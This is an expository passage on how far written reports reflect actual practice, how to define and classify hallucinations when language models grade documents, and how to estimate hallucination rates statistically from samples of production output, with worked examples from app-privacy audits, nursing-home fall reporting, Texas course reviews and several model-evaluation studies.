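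Meyer and Rowan contrasted organisations that depend on conforming to such expectations with those shaped mainly by production and exchange. If they were right, the gap between statements and practice should be wider in the first group. An audit of mobile apps offers a rough test, although its researchers didn't design it as one. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) ran 2,611 Android apps from the Spanish Google Play Store on test phones. They recorded what each app transmitted during two idle minutes and three minutes of automated tapping. They then used a language model to identify which kinds of personal data the developers had declared in their privacy policies. The model had scored an F1 of 0.91 to 0.94 against expert labels on test policies.

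Of the 2,187 apps with a usable policy, 491 (22.5%) sent at least one kind of personal data that the model did not find declared in the policy. Only 1,248 of the apps sent any personal data during the test, and the 491 make up 39% of those. The rate was 49.5% among public-sector apps and 15.1% among popular commercial ones. One would expect this difference from Meyer and Rowan's theory, because a town council's app doesn't have to compete for customers.

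Other results from the same audit fit decoupling less well. Developers also fill in a short privacy label for the app store, and the share of data missing from these labels was similar for public-sector apps (7.1%) and commercial ones (7.9%), though the comparison with labels covers fewer kinds of data. The policies most often omitted technical information such as the phone's model, which is often sent by software components that other companies supply, so a council may not know what its app sends. Ignorance and decoupling would both leave the same gap between policy and traffic, and the audit cannot distinguish them.

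Some of the 491 apparent gaps may be misclassifications, because the model could have overlooked a declaration that was in the policy. Reading a random sample of the flagged policies by hand would show how often this happened. The test also lasted only five minutes per app, so it must have missed some transmissions. *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* (2026) summarises an earlier audit that used a tool called PoliCheck on 13,796 Android apps and found that up to 42.4% misrepresented or omitted certain data flows. The rate depends on the method, but both audits found too many mismatches for anyone to treat a privacy policy as a record of what an app does.

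### Writing aimed at the grader

The gap can grow when authors know they will be graded on what they write. US nursing homes assess their own residents, and Medicare uses those assessments to publish each home's rate of falls with major injury. A home that reports every fall looks worse than one that doesn't. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified serious falls from Medicare's hospital bills and checked whether the homes had reported them. The homes had failed to report 43 percent of these falls, and those with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report them (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025).

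So the homes that looked safest were often the ones that reported least. The inspector general concluded that their low rates probably came from missing reports rather than few falls. This doesn't prove that homes hid falls on purpose, since a badly run home might both miss falls and forget paperwork. Either way, a family choosing a home by its published rate could be choosing the one with the worst records. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), an earlier investigation of care in patients' own homes, found that 55% of such falls were missing from the agencies' assessments.

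### The Texas course audits

In the summer of 2025, a student at Texas A&M University secretly recorded her confrontation with a professor over a lesson on gender identity. A Republican state lawmaker posted the video that fall. The university's president, who had at first defended the professor, fired the professor and resigned days later (Priest, 2026, *Texas A&M sued over teaching limits on race, gender*). Officials said the problem was that the course's content did not match its catalogue description. The chancellor ordered an audit of courses at all 12 universities in the Texas A&M system, which officials presented as a way to make sure students knew what they were signing up for.

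A video had revealed the alleged mismatch, but the audit relied on documents. Internal emails obtained by The Texas Tribune show staff using an AI tool to search syllabi and course descriptions for words that might raise concerns under new policies on race and gender. On September 25, the system's chief strategy officer, Korry Castillo, asked the tool how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she slightly reworded the question. She said that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or "we need to fine tune our requests". Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, warned of an inherent risk of inaccuracy that training could reduce but probably not eliminate. Castillo told colleagues to expect about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries each semester.

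The syllabi presumably stayed the same while the counts changed, so the change is not a grounding gap. "Discuss feminism" could mean a whole unit or one reading, and each new wording may have changed which syllabi counted. Some of the difference may also have been ordinary run-to-run variation. Castillo could have checked for this by sending the same wording several times.

Even a tool that returned the same number every time would be limited by what syllabuses leave out. T. Philip Nichols, a Baylor University professor who studies technology in teaching, told the Tribune that an instructor's choices may not appear in a syllabus at all, so asking a chatbot whether a topic is mentioned reveals nothing about how the class treats it. Two professors can assign the same essay, one to defend it and the other to criticize it. This difference matters a great deal because the policy that the system's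 regents adopted in November restricts *advocating* "race or gender ideology", which happens in the classroom. Some experts also told the Tribune that such tools don't analyse course content at all. That claim is harder to defend, given how closely recent models match trained people on labelling tasks, but Nichols's objection would apply even to a tool that read every syllabus perfectly.

Chris Bryan, a spokesman for the system, replied that the tool was still being tested and that decisions would be made "by people, not software". Human reviewers can catch a tool's misreading of a syllabus by rereading it, but to address the gap Nichols described, they would have to talk to the professor or the students, or attend a class.

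WTAW's *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President* (2026) reported that vice chancellor James Hallmark said in January 2026 that the Texas A&M System had used AI in screening courses. Texas A&M University (2026) then announced that the review at its main campus had covered about 5,400 syllabi and led to six cancelled courses. The president granted exceptions to 48 of the 54 courses that reached him for a final decision. Officials could grant exceptions for a necessary educational purpose, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that they had not defined the term. In August, four professors and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) sued the regents, arguing in part that the restrictions were too vague for faculty to know what they could teach.

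Faculty and department heads modified hundreds of syllabi, but the effect on teaching is harder to judge. Some teaching certainly changed, because a philosophy professor had to remove Plato readings from some of his lectures, and the new rules prohibit teaching material that is not on the approved syllabus. That prohibition is meant to make teaching match the syllabus, but someone would have to observe the classes to check whether it does.

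Administrators at Texas State University asked more directly for new wording. In October 2025 they flagged 280 courses and told faculty to revise titles, descriptions and learning outcomes that the administrators did not consider neutral. They discouraged words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing", and suggested changing "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to something like "Race and Public Health in America". They also supplied a prompt for an AI writing assistant to identify language that signalled advocacy and write three alternatives without it. Faculty had until December 10. A university spokesman called the review "thorough" and "deliberative", but declined to explain how the courses were first flagged. The university's AAUP chapter, which opposes the review, states in its *Open Letter on Academic Freedom for the Public Good* (2026) that administrators used AI to search the course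 database for unwelcome terms.

If an auditor with a perfect model had counted courses with advocacy language before and after these revisions, the count would have fallen, and both counts would have been right about the text. But the auditor would have recorded the same improvement whether a professor rewrote the whole course or accepted the new title and gave the same lectures as before.

### Human reviewers at a desk

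People who grade documents from their desks face the same gap. When a World Bank project ends, the team that ran it writes a completion report with its own ratings. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reviews every report and sets its own ratings, using the evidence in the report and an interview with the project's latest team leader. These reviewers have an advantage over a model that has only the text, because they can ask what "consulted" meant. But the team leader has an interest in how the project looks, and may repeat a mistake already in the report.

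The group therefore also evaluates about 20% of projects in the field, through site visits and interviews with various people involved. The grounding gap exists even when people do the desk reviews, but an institution that replaces those reviewers with a model might lose the chance to notice the gap if it also cuts the visits and interviews.

### Estimating the gap with outside evidence

To estimate *s* and *f*, the agency needs evidence that doesn't depend on the report's author. Hospital bills provided this for the nursing homes, because a hospital bills for treating a broken hip whether or not the home reports the fall. The 43% therefore covers only falls that led to hospital treatment. Researchers can also send in their own observers. For *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (2020), Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues sent people trained to pose as patients to 22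 New Jersey practices unannounced. This let the researchers measure both the care that doctors gave and how faithfully the doctors documented it.

For the March meetings, the agency might use several kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spot:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Where the two wells are | Why the team moved them |
| Interviews with residents | Whether staff asked for their views | Meetings that people have forgotten |
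| Payment records | Travel to the villages in March | Whether staff asked or only announced |
| Vehicle location data | Which villages the team reached | Everything that people said there |

Interviews match the rubric most closely, and the payment records are an easy way to find programmes where the team never travelled. Some questions have no good outside evidence. Berdahl and colleagues had to set aside 16% of the documented examinations because the notes contained only phrases like "respirations unlabored", which don't correspond to any action an observer could confirm.

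The agency can't investigate 10,000 programmes, but it can draw 200 at random from the model's 6,000 "yes" labels and another 200 from its 4,000 "no" labels. Suppose investigators find that 150 of the first 200 programmes consulted people, and 25 of the second. The estimate for the whole collection is then

6,000 × 150/200 + 4,000 × 25/200 = 4,500 + 500 = 5,000

or 50%, with a margin of error that depends on the size of the samples. Auditors who are looking for false claims might be tempted to visit only the "yes" programmes, but they would then never find the 500 that consulted people and failed to mention it. They should also avoid choosing the programmes that are easiest to reach, since a village near the capital may get more attention from staff as well as from auditors.

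This correction fixes the total but not the individual labels. The agency would know that roughly 1,500 of its "yes" labels are wrong about practice, but it could identify only the 50 it has found. The estimate also goes out of date. If the agency publishes its rubric and managers start to include a sentence about meeting residents in every report, *f* will rise, and the agency will no longer be able to use last year's site visits to judge how far to trust this year's reports.

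## What counts as a hallucination in document classification

In document grading, a hallucination is content in the model's output that the supplied document does not support. Even when a report accurately describes meetings held in three villages in March, an agency's model can hallucinate by adding a fourth village, an attendance figure or a remark from a grateful resident.

A model hallucinates when it makes a claim that the document doesn't support, whether or not the claim is true. If a manager's report describes invented meetings, a model that repeats them has not hallucinated. If the report mentions villages without naming their district and the model adds the name, the model has hallucinated, even if the name is right.

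Other writers use the word differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues trace its history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). Machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the input did not support, true or not. They also separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from it. The district is an extrinsic hallucination. As people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean a fluent statement that is false about the world, which is how OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it.

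Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If a model is asked where Holmes lives and answers that he is fictional and has no address, its answer is a hallucination judged against the passage but not against the world. A definition of hallucination therefore needs to state the reference and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For the agency, the reference is the report, which takes precedence over other sources.

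The choice of reference can greatly change a measured hallucination rate. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had judge models, meaning language models that check another model's output, look for hallucinations in 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. GPT-5.4 flagged about 86% of the answers when the prompt asked whether the reference supported them, but about 48% when the prompt counted only contradictions and false specific claims. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell only from 49% to 44%, so the two models evidently interpreted the first prompt differently. The references were so short that almost any elaboration went beyond them, which would happen less often if the reference were a 20,000-word report. But an agency that asks a judge model to "find hallucinations" without defining the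 word still leaves an important decision to the model.

### Misclassification, omission and interpretation

A misclassification is a wrong label under the rubric. Suppose that, under the rubric, telling residents about a plan does not count as asking them. If a report says only that staff told residents where the wells would go, and the model answers "yes" to whether staff asked them, the label is wrong even though the model invented nothing.

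An omission leaves out something that the document contains and the task requires. If the rubric calls for a list of villages and the model lists only two of the three in the document, the third is an omission. On a yes-or-no question, an omission usually appears as a wrong "no", so one answer can be both an omission and a misclassification. The model may also explain that "the report does not mention any meetings" when it does. This is strictly an unsupported statement, but it is more useful to record it as an omission, because the remedy is to find out why the model missed the passage.

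Sometimes two readers label a document differently and neither has made an error. A report might say, "Residents of two villages said they preferred the eastern site." One careful reader infers that staff asked the residents, and another points out that the residents may have volunteered their preference. Both can defend their labels from the report and the rubric. The agency should settle such cases in the rubric instead of counting them in anyone's error rate.

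Published studies often combine these categories. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for summaries of stroke procedures. Of these hallucinations, 45% were errors about which side of the body a blood vessel was on, and another example classified a successful procedure as unsuccessful. In a form with fixed choices, the agency would call both misclassifications. *Trial Files*, which tests summaries of clinical trials, similarly counts any "fabricated, incorrect, or unsupported statement" as a hallucination. Such definitions suit a hospital that wants to know how often a summary is wrong, but they don't measure how often a model makes things up.

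### Hard cases

Suppose a report describes the March meetings and the model returns "yes", but supports this label by quoting a sentence that is not in the report: "We asked every household for its opinion". The quotation is a hallucination even though the label is correct. It doesn't affect the agency's total, but anyone who copies it into an annual report will publish a fabricated quotation.

Fabricated quotations can be common. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* describes a test in which researchers gave Microsoft's Copilot five published collections of interviews and documents and asked for themes with supporting quotations. On average, 57.5% of Copilot's quotations in each study were wholly or partly fabricated. (The paper's text gives 44.5%, but that is the standard deviation in its table.) The researchers also could not find 14.8% of the original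 human analysts' quotations in the collections, but some of those may be genuine because one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews.

The Copilot test used none of the usual refinements to the prompt, and the quotations came mostly from the first two or three pages. In reply, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports that a stepwise analysis of one of the same collections produced 273 quotations, and that all 21 in a sample appeared word for word in the data. That is a small sample from one collection, but it suggests that the hallucination rate depends heavily on how people set up the task.

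In the reverse case, the quotation is genuine but does not support the label. For example, if the model returns "yes" and correctly quotes "The team informed residents of the new well sites", the label is a misclassification. If the model also explains that "staff asked residents for their views", that reason is a hallucination, because the report contains no such statement. A single answer can therefore contain a genuine quotation, a wrong label and an invented reason, so the agency has to check each field separately.

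A true fact from the model's training is harder to classify. Suppose a programme is famous for its village meetings, but its report never mentions them. A model that learned about the meetings from news stories may return "yes". That answer is true of the programme but wrong under the agency's rubric, which covers only what the report describes. Accepting it would favour famous programmes over obscure ones, and nobody could trace the answer to a page. But reading always requires some outside knowledge. If the report mentions Nairobi and the model enters "Kenya" as the country, any reader would accept that the report supports it. The rubric should state how much background knowledge the model may use.

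### Categories that the rubric does not contain

The agency's rubric allows only "yes" and "no", so "partly" is a hallucinated category even if it describes the report rather well. In *Order from Chaos*, Kamen (2025) measured this kind of error. Ten models sorted 8,660 texts into the 690 categories of a standard advertising taxonomy, and the prompt prohibited any other category. For each text, Kamen calculated the share of the model's labels that were outside the taxonomy, then averaged the shares over all texts.

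The average share of invalid labels ranged from 0.7% for GPT-120B to 5.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama returned about 10.5 labels per text, of which about 0.6 were invalid. Up to about 60% of texts could therefore have had at least one invalid label, but the share would be lower if some texts had several.

Invalid categories were only a small part of the disagreement with human experts. The experts assigned about four categories per text, and every model assigned more. The highest precision was 0.47, so on average more than half of even the best models' labels did not match the experts' choices. Some of those extra labels may be defensible.

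Kamen's accuracy figures are less trustworthy. The abstract gives an average of 34%, but the individual scores range from 41% to 55%, and 34% appears to be the percentage by which the best score exceeds the worst. Accuracy also can't be higher than precision under Kamen's formula, but the reported accuracy is higher for all ten models. The invalid-label rates are consistent with the published label counts. The models are now old, and newer ones may be more reliable at using only the listed labels.

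### How much disagreement comes from invention

In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate invention from interpretation in a task close to the agency's. Human reviewers had already answered 17 questions about each of 187 publications on AI in medical education. Long and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same questions, which produced 3,179 pairs of human and model answers. Some questions were simple, such as the publication's title or country, and others required judgement, such as how deeply AI had changed a teaching task. The model had to find relevant quotations, explain how they related to the question, and then answer.

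The AI and human answers disagreed in 769 pairs. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each of these answers with the publication, and two of the researchers developed a scheme to classify the errors.

| Result | Pairs | Share of all 3,179 | Share of the 769 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers complete and justified | 330 | 10.4% | 42.9% |
| Too little detail, or a minor misclassification | 253 | 8.0% | 32.9% |
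| Only the human answer inaccurate | 138 | 4.3% | 17.9% |
| Only the AI answer inaccurate | 47 | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Both inaccurate | 1 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Total | 769 | 24.2% | 100% |

The published summary gives inaccuracy rates of 1.51% for the AI (48 answers) and 4.37% for humans (139), and attributes 18.3% to interpretive differences. This last figure combines the top two rows of the table, which is generous. In the second row at least one answer fell short, for example by listing only some of the countries in which a study took place, which the agency would call an omission. Adding incomplete answers and minor misclassifications to the inaccuracies raises the AI's error rate to about 5.8% and the human rate to about 9.0%, so the AI still does better, but by a smaller ratio.

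The 1.51% consists of omissions and serious misclassifications, so it is not a hallucination rate either. Long and colleagues found no case in which the AI claimed that a publication stated something it did not. But two of the 48 errors were wrong answers about whether a study had used natural language processing, and a stricter reader might count a wrong "yes" there as an invented fact.

The zero may be unreliable for several reasons. The error check covered only disagreements, so it missed any mistake that the AI and the human reviewers both made, which makes 1.51% a minimum. GPT-5-mini may also have missed errors in the pairs it checked. The researchers had revised their prompts until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, so the results may be worse on new questions. They have also applied for a patent on the workflow. They excluded GPT-5 from the analysis because it had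 probably seen the published answers in training. It matched those answers unusually well on several questions and could describe the published review when asked.

Long and colleagues argue that invented answers would affect all questions about equally, whereas the disagreements were concentrated on questions that required judgement. This is not very convincing, because a model may invent more when a document says little about the question. Their comparison of human answers is better evidence. They answered five of the questions again for 30 publications, and the two sets of human answers agreed with each other no more than the AI agreed with people.

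### Rates and their denominators

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report a hallucination rate of 1.47%, which is close to the 1.51% from Long and colleagues only by coincidence. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written medical notes, and their rate is the share of those sentences that were hallucinated. The 1.51% is a share of answers, and by Long and colleagues' own count, none of the answers in that share were hallucinations.

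Rates usually rise with the size of the unit. Suppose the agency extracts ten fields from each report, and each field has a 1% chance of containing a hallucination. If the errors are independent, the share of reports with at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Among 10,000 reports, about 956 would contain a hallucination, although only about 1,000 of the 100,000 fields would. A supplier could advertise a rate of 1% and a critic could complain of nearly 10%, and both would be right. But errors often cluster. If the same 1,000 errors all fell in 100 badly scanned reports, ten in each, only 1% of reports would be affected. The agency therefore can't work out the document rate from the field rate alone and should count affected documents directly. (In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the o3 model's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses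 contained a major incorrect claim.)

A hallucination rate is also incomplete without an omission rate, because a model that leaves every field blank never hallucinates. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) scores the two separately for this kind of task. Asgari and colleagues also report both, and they found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate.

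Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a much larger number under the same name. Its test asks factual questions that models must answer from memory, and it allows them to decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This definition of the hallucination rate divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, and its hallucination rate is about 22/32, or 69%. This does not mean that most of its answers are false.

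OpenAI's article gives all three outcomes for two older models on a test called SimpleQA, which makes the effect of the denominator easy to see. The last column applies the Artificial Analysis formula to the same results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

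A model can improve and still score worse on this measure. If it correctly answers questions that it used to decline, it gives the same number of wrong answers, but they make up a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The rate can also fall sharply mostly because a model declines more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four percentage points. A tendency to answer "I don't know" could also help when a report leaves a question unanswered, but the agency can't use a test of memory to determine how often a model will invent something when it is given the report.

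### What automatic checks catch and miss

A schema is a formal description of the fields and values an output may contain. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments and checks the model's output for syntax errors and for values that are not on a permitted list. If the output fails either check, the software repeats the request until it passes. The paper reports syntax errors in fewer than 3% of cases. Such checks would catch "partly", but they would accept "yes" for all 10,000 of the agency's reports.

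A schema that allows only "yes" or "no" can turn a visible hallucination into an ordinary-looking misclassification. If a report fits neither label well, a model that would have returned "partly" now has to return one of the two. Adding a label such as "unclear" gives the model a valid label for these reports.

Exact matching of quotations catches the invented sentence about every household, but it also rejects genuine quotations when a line break or a curly quotation mark differs. Software can standardise spacing and punctuation before it searches. It can also use fuzzy matching, which accepts any passage above a chosen similarity score, but then the measured hallucination rate depends on that score. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), which excluded text that explained tables and figures, reports rates for the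 same model of 1.44% at a threshold of 80 out of 100, 1.04% at 75 and 0.63% at 70.

Fuzzy matching can also miss the changes that matter most, such as the removal of "not". One common score doubles the number of characters that two texts share in the same order and divides by their combined length. For "The team did not meet residents" and "The team did meet residents", the score is 54/58, or 93 out of 100, which would pass at all three thresholds.

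A quote can match the document exactly and still mislead. For example, the words "the team met residents" appear in the sentence "We found no evidence that the team met residents." Requiring the model to quote whole sentences would prevent this, but someone would still have to judge whether the sentence supports the label.

Matching numbers against the document has a similar weakness, because a figure can appear there and still be the wrong one, as with some of the contract values in the Veterans Affairs review. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends looking for an amount beside a label such as "Total:" and checking that the items add up to the subtotal. Despite the paper's title, matching cannot rule out every hallucination. These checks are useful for budgets and invoices, but not for a classification such as consultation, which doesn't involve a sum.

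Quotation checks rarely apply to "no" labels, so the eight wrong ones in the agency's sample of 200 reports would probably pass both the schema and quotation checks.

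## Estimating a hallucination rate from a sample of production output

To estimate how many of the agency's 10,000 answers contain a hallucination, people have to check a random sample of the answers against the reports, because schema and quotation checks catch only particular errors. Engineers call this production sampling when the answers come from a system in real use.

### Drawing and checking the sample

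The agency first chooses the unit to count, which is the whole answer to one report, including its label, reason and quotation. An answer counts as hallucinated if any part of it contains something the report doesn't support.

The sample is drawn from a list of every answer the system produced, including "no" labels, blank answers and answers that needed a second attempt. An answer missing from the list can't be selected, so the estimated rate won't cover it. If the log keeps only answers that passed the schema check, the estimated hallucination rate applies only to those.

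Next, a random number generator picks 300 answers from the list, because the first 300 may all come from one regional office. If a selected report is a nearly illegible scan, the staff shouldn't swap it for an easier one, since hallucinations may well be more common in bad scans.

People then check each answer against its report. They shouldn't see the model's confidence score or whether a second model approved the answer, because a checker who knows that an answer scored 99% may read it less carefully. They need both the original file and the extracted text. If the extraction software added a percentage that isn't in the original file and the model repeated it, the model hasn't hallucinated, but the agency will still want to know about the error.

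To be sure that nothing in a report supports a statement, a checker may have to read all 20,000 words, which takes about an hour and a half. At that pace, one person would need about three months to check 300 reports.

### From a count of errors to an interval

Suppose the checkers find no hallucinations in the 300 answers. The true rate isn't necessarily zero, because a sample of 300 can easily miss a rare error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 answers are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

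(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The agency can therefore report a 95% upper limit of about 1%, or 100 of its 10,000 reports. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same limit by dividing 3 by the sample size.

Now suppose the checkers find six hallucinations. The best single estimate is 6/300, or 2%, but another random sample might easily have contained three or ten. The Wilson interval gives a range around the estimate. With *r* for the observed rate, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its centre and half-width are

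centre = (*r* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For six in 300, the interval has a centre of 2.6% and a half-width of 1.7 percentage points, so it runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 90 to 430 of the 10,000 reports. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Many textbooks start with a simpler formula, *r* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which here gives 0.4% to 3.6%. It works badly when errors are rare. If the sample of 300 answers contains no errors, the formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, even though the other 9,700 answers could still contain errors.

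The third case is a pilot with four documents and no hallucinations. The same calculation as for 300 clean answers gives a 95% upper bound on the hallucination rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%.

| Hallucinations found | Observed rate | 95% limits | In 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 0% | up to 1.0% | up to about 100 |
| 6 in 300 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% | about 90 to 430 |
| 0 in 4 | 0% | up to 53% | up to about 5,300 |

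(The limits for zero errors are one-sided and leave a 5% chance of a higher rate. The Wilson interval leaves about 2.5% on each side.)

The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and barely on the size of the corpus. A random sample of 300 is nearly as informative about a million reports as about 10,000. Precision improves slowly as the sample grows. To estimate a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point either way, the agency would have to check about 3,000 answers instead of 300.

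### Pilots, complaints and convenient samples

The Stockholm Environment Institute's pilot was this size, with four documents and no observed hallucinations. Each document produced many answers, so the rate per answer may be far below 53%, but four documents are too few to rule out frequent hallucinations with kinds of document the pilot didn't include.

A larger pilot may not help, because staff who set up a pilot tend to choose clean files and revise the prompt until the errors they have noticed disappear. Four hundred such documents would give a narrow interval around a rate that applies only to clean files and familiar errors. The interval formulas account for random sampling error but can't correct for these choices.

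Complaints are an even worse guide to the rate. A programme manager will probably object if the model invents a broken promise, but is less likely to if it invents a grateful resident. The number of complaints also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many people read an answer closely enough to notice an error.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, the image-sharing site where they work. Many users don't report harmful content, including some who were looking for it. When the team measured the share of views that went to content that broke a policy, it correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Complaints are still worth reading because they can reveal a kind of error nobody had thought to look for.

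### Checking some answers more heavily than others

A random sample doesn't have to give every answer an equal chance of being selected. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's reports are poor scans, and the agency wants to examine those more closely. It uses stratified sampling, drawing 150 answers at random from the poor scans and 150 from the other 9,000 reports. The checkers find 12 hallucinations among the poor scans and one among the rest.

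Each poor scan in the sample stands for 1,000/150, or about 7 reports, while each of the others stands for 9,000/150, or 60. The estimated number of hallucinated answers is therefore

12 × 1,000/150 + 1 × 9,000/150 = 80 + 60 = 140

or 1.4% of the corpus. Simply dividing the 13 errors by 300 gives 4.3%, about three times too high, because poor scans are half of the sample but only a tenth of the corpus. The weighted estimate is only slightly more precise than one from 300 ordinary random draws would be, and a single extra error among the good scans would raise it from 1.4% to 2.0%. The main gain is a separate rate for poor scans, 8%, which might persuade the agency to scan them again.

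Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, needed weights for a similar reason. In their system, one model answers cardiology questions from memory, and another splits each answer into claims and checks them against European guidelines. To find out how often the claims that passed this check were wrong, they had a stronger model review the verdicts on 300 of them, and it disputed 11. A practising doctor then judged all 11, plus 89 drawn at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

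The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 disputed claims and 2 of the 89 others. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 1.0% + 2.2% = 3.2%

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Pooling the two groups would have given 5 in 100, or 5%. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but by their own figures the factor is only about 1.6. What pooling triples is the influence of the disputed claims, which make up 11% of the doctor's sample and 3.7% of the 300.

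The study's figure of 1.7% for final answers with a genuine error includes only the 49 errors that the checking model was still flagging at the end. The 3.2% error rate from the doctor's review implies about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the checking model had accepted, with an interval of 95 to 963. The system would have left most of these in place, because it rewrites only claims that the checking model rejects.

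Dobi and colleagues go further and give every item its own probability of selection. Content that breaks a given policy is rare on Pinterest, so an even sample would contain few examples of it. But the company's safety models already assign each item a risk score. The team draws items with probabilities proportional to

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

where *C* is the number of views that day, *s* is the risk score, and the exponents ν and γ control how much each one counts. The small constant ε keeps even the safest-looking items in the draw, because no weighting can make up for items that have no chance of selection. To estimate the share of views that went to violating content, the team divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, *p*:

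estimated share = Σ(*C* × *Y* / *p*) / Σ(*C* / *p*)

Here *Y* is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. An item that was four times as likely to enter the sample counts for a quarter as much, so a mistaken risk score doesn't bias the result.

Over a year of daily use, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. The company keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't judge how precise they are. A language model does the labelling, and people check a random sample of its work. Its mistakes can greatly affect the estimated rate when violations are rare.

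It is possible to chase risky items too hard. In a simulation with samples of 10,000, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With such extreme probabilities, a few low-risk items that happen to enter the sample carry enormous weights. Survey statisticians summarise this loss as an effective sample size:

(Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*²

where *a* is each item's weight, here *C*/*p*. If all the weights are equal, this is just the number of items. At γ = 4 it was about 1% of that number, so by this measure the 10,000 items were worth only about 100.

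### Several errors in one document

The interval formulas for a simple random sample assume that the units are independent, but errors in the same document often aren't. Suppose the agency counts fields instead of answers and, to save reading time, checks all ten fields from each of 30 reports. It again has 300 units, but if a bad scan ruins all ten fields and a good scan ruins none, it has only 30 independent observations. Finding no errors then gives an upper limit of 9.5% instead of 1%.

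Most cases are less extreme. The design effect estimates how many times larger a clustered sample has to be to match an independent one:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of units per document and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten fields per report and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 300 fields are then worth about 107 independent ones, and the upper limit for zero errors is about 2.8%.

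The cardiology study shows how strong clustering can be. Masimov and colleagues ran each of their 160 questions through the system 12 times, three times with each of four search configurations. The checking model flagged 606 claims in its first pass, of which only 160 were distinct. The 284 that proved to be real hallucinations included only 59 distinct claims, in 39 questions. Even among the five errors in the doctor's sample, two were the same mistake in different answers, a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

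An agency can avoid most of this by counting documents, or by checking one randomly chosen field from each of 300 reports. But checking one field doesn't save much work if the checker has to read the whole report anyway.

### Changes over time

A measured rate applies to the period the sample covers and to the model version, prompt and software in use at the time. It can change if the provider updates the model, the agency edits the prompt, or a new regional office starts sending reports in a different format. One sample may be enough if the agency grades all its reports in one week, but the agency has to keep sampling if reports arrive all year.

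It is hard to detect a change in the rate with a small sample. Suppose the agency checks 300 answers a month and finds six hallucinations in March and 12 in April. The observed rate doubled, but a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the true rate hadn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4%, the agency would need to check about 1,100 answers each month. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, which lets it detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual rate.

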